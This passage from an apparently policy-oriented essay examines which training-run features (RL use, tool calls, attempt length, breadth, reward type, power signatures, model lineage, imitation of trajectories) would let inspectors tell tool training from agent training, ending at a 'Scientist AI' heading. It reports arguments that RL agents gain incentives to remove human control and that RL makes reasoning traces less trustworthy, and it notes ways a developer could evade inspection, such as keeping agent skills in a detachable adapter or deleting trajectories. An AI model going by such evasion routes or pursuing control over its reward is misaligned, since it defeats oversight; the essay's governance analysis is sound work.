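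It can even be unclear which model did the work. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy, Anthropic's coding harness automatically passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot encountered such substitutions in 35% of the tasks when it tested Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming jobs. The resulting score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work, so an inspector who wanted to know how Anthropic had trained the system behind it would need both models' training records, neither of which is public.

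## Which features of a training run could tell the two apart?

Even if a law gave inspectors all the training records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private, including every specialist model's task lists, scoring scripts and trajectories, the inspectors would still have to decide which features identify a prohibited run. A prohibited run is one that prepares a model to work as a general-purpose agent. The possible features range from any use of RL to the history of the base model, but most of them also appear in the training of products that a tools-only rule is meant to permit.

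### Any use of reinforcement learning

There is a serious argument for drawing the line at RL. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it if they might withhold that reward. They see particular risk in RL agents that plan over long periods far better than people do, although they find a similar incentive in other long-term planning agents. Because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger, they would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this sort.

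*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from around December 2024, goes further and objects to RL in the core training of any general model. It argues that a model trained only to predict human text is under little pressure to exceed human ability. Such a model also has no reason to plan, because it learns to get one token right at a time. In RL, the score for the whole attempt applies to every token, so training favours early choices that improve the result much later. The writer expects this to teach strategy and to make the chain of thought less trustworthy, because RL rewards the result, not an honest account of how the model reached it.

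The writer would still allow harnesses and preference tuning, but objects to "open-ended RL", which makes a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero fits this argument well, since it began to check its own work without being shown how. This distinction would also be practical, because an inspector could tell from the code and logs whether a run had used RL.

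One commenter replied that OpenAI's o1 and o3 used RL only "to arrive at correct answers", not to accomplish things in the world. The writer agreed that RL on real-world tasks is far more dangerous than RL on mathematics, but considered both more dangerous than plain language modelling. This is a large concession because it makes the kind of task matter more than whether RL was used.

Another commenter, a machine-learning researcher, thought RL could make a model safer than an equally capable model trained without it. The researcher imagined a large model and a small one that are equally good at a kind of arithmetic. The large model learned from examples to give the answer at once. The small one couldn't do that, so it learned through RL to write out its steps. People can read those steps, while the large model's method is hidden in its weights. The writer answered that a developer can get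 written reasoning from a model without open-ended RL. The researcher doubted that such a model would ever be much good at long problems.

The researcher also asked why preference tuning should be exempt, since it too can use RL. The writer answered that such tuning adds little capability and is intended to make models helpful. An inspector would then have to judge intentions, which is hard when one reward targets both capability and helpfulness. Cursor, for example, rewarded Composer 2 for both correct code and good communication in the same run.

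The broad version of this line would flag nearly every chatbot. The narrower version would still flag R1, which could not even run a search. It would also miss some agents, such as K2-Horizon's 32-billion-weight model, which had no RL but completes most of the tasks in a command-line test.

### Tool calls and live environments

An inspector could ignore RL on written answers and look for runs in which the model makes tool calls. This test would not flag R1 or most preference tuning, but it would flag a chat product that searches the web before it answers, as o3 does. It would also flag some mathematics models. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ReTool, which uses RL to teach a model when to run code in the middle of its reasoning, although the user still receives only an answer.

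As in the calendar example, single-answer training and agent training both need repositories and tests, so an inventory of the developer's machines would not be enough to tell them apart. Only the trajectories show whether the model received the test results.

It may help to separate calls that only look something up from calls that change something, such as a file or a booking. A person using a tool system would presumably mind look-ups much less. But DeepSeek trained V3.2 as an agent partly on travel-planning tasks in which the model called look-up functions. A command line allows both kinds of call, so the inspector would have to classify each command.

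If a prohibited agent learned from recorded trajectories, its final training run may contain no live tool calls. The inspector would then need the training data as well as the environment logs.

### Steps per attempt

The theoretical case for looking at the length of action sequences is stronger than the case for looking at tool calls. Osogami argues that people can recognise a single harmful action and exclude it when they develop an agent, and that a short series of actions is not much riskier. Nobody can be as confident about thousands or millions of optimised actions. He proposes extending the permitted length gradually, so that an agent may take T actions in a row once experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 have very low risk. His limit applies to agents in operation, however they were developed, so an inspector who applied it to training would be using it for a different purpose.

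In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to repair software, each in a different coding harness. In one harness, OpenHands SDK, the average training attempt grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1 over the run. A limit of 60 turns would therefore have permitted the run at the start and prohibited it at the end.

The harness also affects the number of turns. On test tasks, the number of turns with tool calls rose from 69.9 to 106.7 in OpenHands SDK but only from 63.6 to 76.9 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The two runs had the same starting model, training tasks and algorithm, but they would end up on opposite sides of a 100-turn limit.

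Some products that only answer questions also need very long training attempts. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research assistant with 9 billion weights that answers questions by searching the web and examining images. They raised its limit on tool calls in stages to 75 turns, because a weak model wastes a large allowance on fruitless searches. Users ask the assistant a question and get an answer, as they would with a tool, but its training attempts could be about as long as those of the coding agents.

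Developers also count steps in different ways. *psRL* (2026) describes a shift from treating a whole trajectory as one training example to splitting it into examples that each contain one step and everything before it. An inspector who counted actions per example would find one, whether the attempt had taken one step or eighty. The average number of turns can also mislead. In one of Du and colleagues' experiments, training broke down and the model wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of making valid tool calls. The average attempt fell from 18.9 turns to about one, so the last part of a failed agent run looked like single-answer training.

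A model trained on short attempts is not necessarily limited to short tasks in use. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method that prepares a model for much longer reasoning through RL on short attempts, with summaries to carry the work forward. The method was for reasoning, not action, so it only suggests that the same might be true of agents.

Checking these features need not require very intrusive access. Du and colleagues' monitoring software shows the number of turns, why each attempt ended, and the full transcript beside its score. It can export all this as a web page that people can read without access to the computers. An inspector would still need some assurance that the page was complete and genuine.

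### Breadth of environments

Of these features, breadth is closest to what Aguirre wants to prevent, because his rules allow competent agents that are narrow and controllable. There is also evidence that breadth improves ability. Cui and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on trajectories from many kinds of task made agents more robust and better at unfamiliar work, and DeepSeek found something similar with RL in its artificial environments.

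The number of environments is a poor measure of breadth. Du and colleagues trained on 2,699 tasks, each with its own repository snapshot and tests. Meituan's method would count each task as an environment, giving a larger total than the 1,827 environments DeepSeek built for its general agent tasks. But all 2,699 tasks are repairs to code repositories, while DeepSeek's include work very different from programming, such as planning a holiday. An inspector would have to count kinds of work instead, and a regulator would have to decide whether, for example, web design and database repair are one kind or two.

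Developers also train ordinary chatbots for a broad range of tasks, including poems, tax advice and homework help, so breadth alone cannot identify an agent. A test for breadth has to exclude tasks that the model completes in a single reply, which makes task length part of the definition.

It could miss agents whose training looked narrow. A command line gives access to almost anything a computer can do, and Xiaomi found that RL on coding tasks also improved its model's general reasoning. It is uncertain how far such skills carry over from repairing software to work like running a business. A developer that trains specialists separately may also produce one broad model from several narrow runs, so the inspector would need the task lists from every run. Companies may resist handing these over because they reveal a lot about planned products.

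### What the reward measures

Whether the reward comes from human approval or from the outcome of a task might help tell the two apart, because people approve of a good answer, while an agent has to get something done. In a related contrast, Cui and colleagues write that preference tuning often treats each response separately, while agentic RL optimises the total reward over a whole trajectory.

Outcome rewards are as common for models that only answer as for agents. R1 got its score from a program that compared its answer with the correct one. Du and colleagues gave their coding agents 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 if it did not. Both records would show a column of ones and zeros. Human approval can also help train an agent, as it did with Cursor's Composer.

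Many runs would fall on both sides of this line. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic checkers, judging models and human preferences as sources of reward, and notes that developers can combine these sources or score intermediate steps.

The scoring scripts are still worth reading, because they show what kind of behaviour the developer wanted. The inspector should compare them with a sample of scored attempts. Du and colleagues found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, a fault made the scoring program apply the reference solution itself, so the score did not measure the model's work. They removed those tasks from the pool.

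### The share of text spent reasoning

In *LEGO-RL*, agent training increased the share of reasoning in the model's output. One might expect a decrease, since a tool's output would seem to be mostly reasoning and explanation, and an agent's mostly actions.

Du and colleagues defined the reasoning share as the proportion of characters in a response that lie outside tool calls, so the text of an edit or a command counted as action. They measured the share on the same 120 test tasks throughout training. It rose from 0.22 to 0.39 in OpenHands SDK and from 0.18 to 0.39 in Claude Code. By the end, the models were taking more turns and writing more reasoning relative to their actions.

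Whether the share rises or falls therefore doesn't indicate whether a run is training an agent. The level might be more useful than the trend. R1 made no tool calls, so its share by this definition would be 1, far above 0.39, but this comparison only repeats the test for tool calls. Models like o3, which reason at length and make a few searches, would probably fall in between, and nobody has published comparable figures for them.

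The level also depends on the definition, and Du and colleagues note that scoring against visible prose alone would roughly double all their figures. Early in training, the share was lower on tasks the model found hard, so the choice of tasks affected the result too. The evidence comes from one base model with a single run in each harness. The starting value for Claude Code comes from an earlier run with the same settings. Du and colleagues do not claim to know why the share rose.

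To measure it at all, an inspector would need the complete transcripts, including any reasoning that the developer hides from its users.

### The mix of generation and weight updates

The features so far require access to the developer's files. An inspector might prefer one that is visible from outside the building, and the obvious candidate is the pattern of computing. RL alternates between generating text and updating weights, whereas pretraining consists almost entirely of weight updates and serving customers consists of generating text.

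Power measurements can already distinguish some kinds of computing work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software separated training, text generation and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. It detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They warn that the meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself", so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off. Neither study included RL among its types of training.

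Even a method that recognised RL perfectly would have to distinguish RL that trains agents from RL that trains models to produce answers, and their profiles overlap. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that generating attempts took over 70% of the time in agentic RL. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating attempts can take 70% of the computing resources for models that write long chains of thought. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and more than 90% for reasoning models, and measured 49% and 58% themselves, depending on answer length.

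How the machines are arranged also affects how long the computers that update the weights wait for new attempts. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a software-engineering run with a carefully optimised system, they waited about 25% of the time. In *LEGO-RL*, they waited 41% of the time with one harness and 66% with another. All three runs trained coding agents.

The share of tokens that a model reads rather than writes might distinguish the two better. An agent has to read every result that its tool calls return, and Gao and colleagues found that one model read 77% of the tokens in its attempts and another read 86%. In RL on single answers, the model writes a much larger share. But a customer who uploads a long contract and asks for a summary also gives the model far more to read than to write. Gao and colleagues' system runs training attempts on spare capacity in the chips that serve customers, so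 one machine can be handling both training and customer requests.

The pattern of computing would not show what a model is learning either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that chip activity would look very similar whether the same model was answering questions about sports or about cybersecurity. An inspector could use power measurements to find training that a developer had not declared, but would need the training records to classify it.

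### The lineage of the base model

A training run may add only a little to what the model could already do. Before RL, Du and colleagues' starting model fixed 57.2% to 64.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. Afterwards, the three trained copies fixed 66.6% to 70.4%. An inspector who wanted to know where the starting model's ability came from would have to ask the Qwen team at Alibaba, which made the base model.

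A model's lineage also includes its teacher models. Tai and colleagues used a stronger model to grade their assistant's words in the first steps of RL. In the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a machine-learning researcher suggested that training on text from an RL-trained model might have much the same effect as RL. If so, a ban on RL would also have to cover training on such text.

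Lineage flags too many harmless products. A small company might fine-tune a popular open model to summarise medical letters. If the open model had learned from agents, the summariser would have a suspect lineage, although the company's own training involved no agents. Lineage can also miss an agent. A developer could train one from scratch, with no outside models or borrowed data, so a clean lineage before the run doesn't show whether the run itself produced an agent.

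Lineage is also the hardest feature to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks on public products would not reveal a model's training history. The records may belong to several companies in different countries, and some may have deleted theirs.

### Breadth together with length

Combining two features helps only if they misclassify different products. Checking for tool calls as well as attempt length would add little, because long attempts nearly always involve tool calls. Combining breadth with length would help much more, because breadth alone wrongly flags ordinary chatbots as agents, while length alone does the same to narrow research assistants.

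There is also reason to expect the combination of length and variety to matter. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a system that succeeds at them must work out what its surroundings are like, get past obstacles and return to its original aim each time. Practice at many kinds of long task could teach this as a general skill, while practice at only one kind might teach just the obstacles of that kind.

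| | Short attempts | Long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of task | R1-Zero: mathematics and other problems with checkable answers | *LEGO-RL*: software repair; *Long-MDR*: research questions |
| Many kinds of task | Preference tuning for a general chatbot | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601; Kimi K3 |

The combination would prohibit only the two systems in the bottom right-hand corner, which are also the ones that most resemble the general-purpose agents in Aguirre's proposal. It would still miss an agent that learned by imitation, unless the inspector counted recorded trajectories as well as live attempts. It would also have to cover the whole lineage, because a developer's five narrow specialists would each pass if inspected separately.

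Kimi K3 is also a chat product, so whether flagging it is a mistake depends on the law. Flagging it is correct under Aguirre's test of capability, but under a rule about use it is wrong for every customer who only asks questions.

### When prohibited runs are rare

An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on what share of runs are prohibited. In a hypothetical example, developers declare 200 training runs, of which 4 produce prohibited agents. A feature such as tool calls during RL appears in all 4 and in 150 of the 196 permitted runs. The inspector gets 154 alarms, of which 4 (2.6%) are correct. Choosing runs at random would be right 2% of the time. The feature is mainly useful for clearing the other 46 runs.

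Now suppose the inspector sets a stricter threshold, such as a high minimum number of steps. It catches 2 of the 4 prohibited runs and flags 40 permitted ones. The inspector has much less work to do, but only 2 of the 42 alarms, or 4.8%, are right.

To catch all 4 prohibited runs and be right at least half the time, the inspector needs a feature that appears in no more than 4 of the 196 permitted runs, or about 2%. No single feature in this section is nearly that rare among permitted runs, because agent training is so common in ordinary products. By looking for breadth and length together, the inspector might catch 3 of the 4 prohibited runs and flag 12 permitted ones, again with invented numbers. Then 3 of 15 alarms, or 20%, would be right, which is ten times the rate from choosing runs at random.

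The table compares the features, with "permitted" meaning a product that only answers or assists.

| Feature | Permitted products that have it | Could a prohibited agent lack it? | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of RL | Most chatbots; reasoning models such as R1 | Yes, if it learned by imitation | Training code and logs |
| Tool calls and live environments | Chat with web search; mathematics models that run code | Yes, in the final run, if it learned from recorded trajectories | Trajectories and training data |
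| Many steps per attempt | Research assistants | Possibly, if skills from short attempts carry over to long ones | Complete attempts, before anyone divides them into examples |
| Broad range of environments | General chatbots, if single replies count | Possibly, if narrow skills carry over | Task lists from every run |
| Reward for task outcomes | Reasoning models; single-answer coding models | Yes, if the reward comes from users' approval | Scoring scripts and a sample of scored attempts |
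| Low share of reasoning | Unknown; no comparable figures | Yes; the share rose during agent training | Full transcripts, including hidden reasoning |
| Mix of generation and updates typical of RL | Reasoning models | Yes, if it learned by imitation | Power meters or chip logs, plus records to interpret them |
| Agents in the lineage | Any product built on an open model that learned from agents | Yes, if the developer trained it from the beginning | Records from every earlier developer and teacher |
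| Breadth together with length | Chat products that share a model with an agent | Yes, if it learned by imitation or from narrow tasks | Task lists and complete attempts across the whole lineage |

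## Can an agent be built from a model that was not trained as one?

An inspector who looks for agentic RL will miss any agent built without it. This matters more if such agents can perform well. A developer could train a model on single answers and then train it to imitate recordings of agents, or could leave the weights unchanged and rely on the harness. Researchers have tried both, and others have measured what agentic RL adds to a model that has already learned by imitation.

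### Kimi-Dev: single answers first

In the most direct experiment, Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Kimi-Dev*, September 2025) trained a model with 72 billion weights to repair software in a fixed workflow, where ordinary code decides the order of the steps and each step is one question and one answer. The model reads a bug report and a list of files, and names the files that need changing. The workflow then supplies their contents, and the model writes a patch, which is a set of edits. In a separate role, the model writes a test that should fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one.

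RL trained the model only to write patches and tests. The model made ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems. A patch scored 1 if the repaired program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, with no credit for layout or sensible intermediate steps. The model never saw the test results, so this was single-answer training of the kind that produced R1.

In the workflow, Kimi-Dev solved 60.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for any workflow system at the time. It wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each bug, and the workflow ran the patches against the tests and submitted the patch that did best. With only one patch and one test per bug, it solved 48.0%.

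Yang and colleagues then turned the model into an agent by imitation alone, fine-tuning it on 5,016 trajectories published by another group, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired programs in a harness called SWE-Agent. The agent could choose its own steps and take up to 100 turns, and it solved 48.6% of the bugs in a single attempt. This is almost the same as the workflow's result with one patch, so the drop from 60.4% mostly reflects the number of attempts. With ten attempts per bug, the agent solved 74.0% at least once, while the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

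One bug in the mathematics program SymPy shows what the agent gained from its freedom. Some objects had an attribute they should not have had, because a parent class lacked a declaration. All 40 workflow attempts picked the wrong file. The agent also got it wrong at first, but it ran a short script and saw that the attribute was still there. It then listed every parent class, found the faulty one and corrected it.

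The researchers also varied the number of trajectories and compared Kimi-Dev with Qwen2.5-72B, the base model from which they had built it. The base model needed all 5,016 trajectories, about 1.5 × 2²⁸ tokens, to reach its best score. Kimi-Dev matched that score with 2²³ tokens, or 100 trajectories:

(1.5 × 2²⁸) / 2²³ = 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48

Single-answer training and the preparation for it therefore cut the amount of agent data needed by a factor of 48. An inspector would have to find about 8 million tokens of trajectories in the fine-tuning data instead of 400 million.

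Most of what carried over was skill at writing the patch. Over three runs of the test, the agent built from Kimi-Dev got its first fix right 605 times, compared with 484 for the agent built from the base model. Checking and revising the fix added 113 more successes for Kimi-Dev's agent and 94 for the base model's. So 121 of the Kimi-Dev agent's 140 extra successes came from getting the first fix right, which is what single-answer training practises. Kimi-Dev's agent also kept solving more bugs beyond 70 turns, while the base model's agent gained little after about 50.

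### What Kimi-Dev had already seen

Kimi-Dev's training included some agent work before RL. Yang and colleagues had mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens. Roughly 50 billion were patches, 20 billion were sequences of programmers' edits, and the rest came from 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, repeated four times. About half of the synthetic text contained written-out reasoning, and the other half showed an agent at work. For the agent half, a model opened and searched files through simulated tool calls. The researchers also rewrote programmers' edits as an agent's actions and used the programmers' notes on those edits as the agent's reasoning.

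About 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens were agent-like text, counting repetitions. An inspector who treated recorded trajectories as agent training would have flagged Kimi-Dev at this stage. This text may also explain part of the factor of 48. A copy of the model that had gone through mid-training but not RL caught up with the finished Kimi-Dev once both had been trained to imitate 200 trajectories.

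An experiment with an NVIDIA model also suggests that single-answer RL helps only modestly. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), this training raised the model's score from 41.9% to 44.3% in a workflow and from 49.8% to 50.8% as a free-running agent. The model had already imitated 125,000 examples of agents repairing software, so it had less left to learn than Kimi-Dev.

Kimi-Dev also depended on an existing agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for its trajectories. Claude scored 62.3% in the same harness, compared with Kimi-Dev's 48.6%. The September 2025 version of Kimi K2, whose RL had included repairing software in sandboxes, scored 69.2%, although it has about 14 times as many weights as Kimi-Dev. But agentic RL did not guarantee a better agent, since a 32-billion-weight model trained with agentic RL alone scored only 42.2%.

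These scores are from 2025, except for the NVIDIA model's, which were published in March 2026, and the benchmark has since lost much of its value. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93% to 95% on 391 of the 500 tasks. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended a different test because solutions were leaking into training data. The Chinese version, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), adds that OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of those rejected correct solutions. The scores are still useful for comparing versions of a model within one experiment, but they are a poor measure of what agents can do today.

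### Copying an agent without seeing its reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories included the reasoning behind each action. Companies now often hide their models' reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested whether a model could learn to be an agent from the visible actions alone.

Their students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which reason well about single questions but are weak at long tasks. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For each of the teacher's turns, the researchers built a training example with an empty space where the reasoning would go, followed by the action. In a second version, they added the short summary of the reasoning that OpenAI supplies to customers. They trained the student to minimise

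L(θ) = −(1/Nₜ) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) + (1/Nᵣ) Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

The left-hand sum covers the Nₜ tokens in the teacher's actions and, where the researchers included them, the summaries. Each token yᵢ follows a history hᵢ of earlier actions and results. Minimising L makes these tokens more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The right-hand sum covers Nᵣ tokens from answers that the student generated before training, mostly about mathematics and everyday questions. It penalises the student for moving away from its original predictions, p₀, so that it keeps its ability to answer questions.

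The table gives the percentage of tasks each student completed. AppWorld is a test in which an agent operates everyday apps for a user.

| Student | Test | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 88.2 |
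| Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 |

For AppWorld, 270 trajectories were enough. The students still reasoned in their own style before acting, although the researchers had never shown them a full example of an agent's reasoning. They remained far behind their teacher. The SWE-bench results come from one training run per student, on 2,970 successful trajectories.

Hiding a model's reasoning therefore does not stop others from copying much of its behaviour as an agent. Kopiczko and colleagues put everything the student model learned into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch off. This method would also complicate an inspection of the weights, because a company could show an inspector the original question-answering model and keep the agent skills in a separate file.

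Larger models get much further by imitation. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) mid-trained a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model on 280 billion tokens, about a tenth of them from agents' trajectories. After fine-tuning on more examples, without any RL, the model solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, a newer test with longer tasks, it solved only 15.7%, compared with 11.7% for a copy that had skipped mid-training.

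Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of the trajectories in a smaller model. After the same fine-tuning, the model scored 59.7% without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training on ordinary software data, and 63.5% when that data included trajectories. An inspector would easily find these trajectories, because each one keeps its harness's instructions and list of tool calls. Programmers' edits rewritten as an agent's actions, as in Kimi-Dev, could be harder to recognise if the developer used a less obvious format.

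### How many long examples a model needs

Mid-training on trajectories helps, but a commercial model's pretraining data is too large and varied for researchers to trace where its ability to plan comes from. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models from scratch on a game in which the models combine ingredients to make a target item. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium tasks six to eight, and long tasks at least nine.

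A model trained only on short tasks learned the individual steps but could rarely combine them to complete longer tasks. Given eight tries at each task, it completed 93.1% of the short tasks at least once, 0.8% of the medium ones and none of the long ones. Training on all the medium examples as well raised its success on long tasks to only 2.7%. Adding 5% of the long examples raised it to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%.

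This fits Kimi-Dev's results. Single-answer training can teach a model the parts of a job, and a fairly small number of long examples can then teach it to combine them. Somebody still has to supply those examples, so searching the training data for long trajectories might reveal that a developer trained the model as an agent. However, the game is far simpler than software repair, and a large model's ordinary training text, such as tutorials and records of programmers' work, may already contain long sequences of actions.

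### What the harness adds by itself

A developer could also skip the agent data and put a question-answering model in a loop. Kopiczko and colleagues tested the untrained students this way, in a harness with a command line. Qwen3-4B, which answered about 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, solved 2.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the 32-billion-weight model solved 5.8%. The models could act in the loop, but they lacked the skill to keep a long task on track. A much stronger question-answering model might do better.

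A very simple harness is enough for models that already work well as agents. Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, offers one tool, a command line, and doesn't shorten the history when it grows too long. Claude Code adds separate tools for searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic summaries. Across the four models they tested on a large set of tasks, scores in the two harnesses differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating a run in the same harness.

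There were exceptions. With one model, a harness called OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not let the model continue after a reply hit the length limit. With another model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar overall pattern on a newer benchmark, where the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. The three models in that comparison were all capable agents, which helps explain why the choice of model also made little difference.

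Older or weaker models depend more on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench Verified results that, depending on the harness, range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This trend may not hold for every kind of work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison in which better models gained less from the harness on bug repair but more on open-ended programming.

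The type of task matters too. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of GAIA, a test of general assistants, in which the harness changed the same model's score by up to 28 points. Memory makes a large difference when space is short. According to Liu and Han, the changes in Lewis's experiment nearly doubled a small model's score when it had room for only 20,000 tokens. Time and space limits can also matter. When Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page moved to a better harness, better environments and higher token limits in February 2026, the models' scores rose significantly, though it's unclear how much each improvement contributed.

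*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) comes closest to adding the parts of a harness one at a time. It tested whether four unchanged models followed banking rules in 156 cases, using five harnesses: a fixed pipeline, a loop with tool calls, a version in which the model had to search for the rules, one with long memory, and one with a reviewer. Average scores across the models ranged only from 87.3% with search to 92.1% with the reviewer, though one model's scores ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% with the same two harnesses. The cases test compliance rather than persistence, so they may understate the value of memory in a job that lasts for days.

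A capable agent needs only a simple loop and a command line, which any customer could supply. An inspector who found no such harness in the developer's files would therefore have only weak evidence that the model is a tool.

### How much agentic RL still adds

If imitation could do everything that agentic RL does, looking for agentic RL would be nearly pointless. Measurements of the difference vary widely.

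The largest recent gain comes from *ExecCritic* (2026), which trained an agent to write tests that fail on a faulty program and pass on the corrected one. After imitating 5,000 trajectories, the agent succeeded on 39.6% of tasks, and further imitation was bringing diminishing gains. Agentic RL then raised its success rate to 62.2%. A likely reason is that recorded trajectories show a model how someone else succeeded, while RL also penalises the model's own common mistakes.

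*Salesforce Koa* (2026) compares imitation with RL, starting from a model that had already been through RL. On a test of tool calls over several turns, further imitation lowered the score from 54.1% to 53.3%, while RL raised it to 59.5%. On a second test, of long conversations, imitation scored 70.0% and RL 69.4%.

In other cases, RL added little. Singhal and colleagues struggled to get clear gains from RL after strong fine-tuning of their smaller model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), RL after imitation raised the average score of a model with 8 billion weights only slightly, to 21.7% across three tests. Without imitation first, RL failed and left the average at 3.6%. A weak model rarely succeeds at a long task, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. Imitation can therefore replace agentic RL, or it can make agentic RL work.

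Men and colleagues' game helps explain why the gains differ so much. A model trained only on good plans completed 79.3% of tasks on average, and RL made almost no difference. When half of the ways of planning in the training data were poor, the model completed 26.1%, and RL raised this to between 36% and 40%. When two-thirds were poor, it completed 15.2%, and RL on short tasks raised this to 22.6%. RL on medium or long tasks did not help, because good and bad steps were so mixed together that a single score at the end could not separate them. On-policy distillation from a good teacher worked better, raising the average to about 34%.

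The table lists these gains alongside two results discussed earlier, for Meituan's LongCat model and for Du and colleagues' coding agents. All figures are success rates in per cent, but the tests differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Experiment | Starting point | Before agentic RL | After agentic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExecCritic* | Imitation of 5,000 trajectories | 39.6 | 62.2 |
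| LongCat, VitaBench | Mid-training on artificial trajectories | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| Du and colleagues, three harnesses | An open model already good at repairs | 57.2 to 64.0 | 66.6 to 70.4 |
| *Salesforce Koa* | An open model that had already had RL | 54.1 | 59.5 |
| Men and colleagues, half the plans poor | Pretraining on the game | 26.1 | 36.2 to 39.6 |
| Men and colleagues, good plans only | Pretraining on the game | 79.3 | 79.0 to 79.4 |

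A developer who avoided agentic RL could thus lose between 0 and about 20 percentage points. A company competing to sell the best agent would probably not accept a loss near the top of that range, so a check for agentic RL could still catch the leading developers, or slow them down if they tried to do without it. The check would be much less useful against someone who only needs a competent agent. NVIDIA's model, trained by imitation alone, solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified in October 2026, about the same as the 74.9% OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The results come from different harnesses and may reflect leaked solutions, but they suggest that imitation can match, on some tasks, what the best agents could do about a year earlier.

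Imitation also depends on having an agent to copy. If every developer stopped agentic RL, nobody would produce better agents to copy that way, and progress by imitation might slow. But existing agents would remain available, as would their recorded trajectories. Singhal and colleagues' collection contains more than a million, and Kimi-Dev needed only 100 to match what its base model learned from 5,016. An inspector would therefore have to search fine-tuning data for very few examples, which a developer could buy or download and could delete after use.

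## Could a useful system be trained in a way that is visibly not agent training?

An inspector is unlikely to find a hundred trajectories that a developer has deleted. Telling a tool from an agent is much easier when the whole training record looks nothing like an agent's. Systems with such records provide the strongest case for keeping the line between tools and agents. Much valuable work is prediction, such as working out a molecule's shape or the chance that a treatment will help. A developer can train a predictor on a fixed set of facts without rewarding it for getting something done.

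### Narrow scientific models

AlphaFold is the best-known example. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict proteins' shapes from their sequences, using proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. Each update was meant to reduce the difference between the model's prediction and the measurement. The team also trained the model on a large set of its own confident predictions, so a rule against learning from one's own outputs would wrongly flag it as an agent. But the training record has no tool calls, no results returned mid-attempt, and no score for completing a task.

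Narrow models can also be the best available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that smaller models are outperforming larger ones in molecular biology. One of them, MSAPairformer, has 111 million weights, about an eighth as many as the smallest K2-Horizon model. However, a protein model can't read a contract or explain a tax form. A tools-only rule that permitted only narrow models would take away most of what people use chatbots for.

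### Scientist AI

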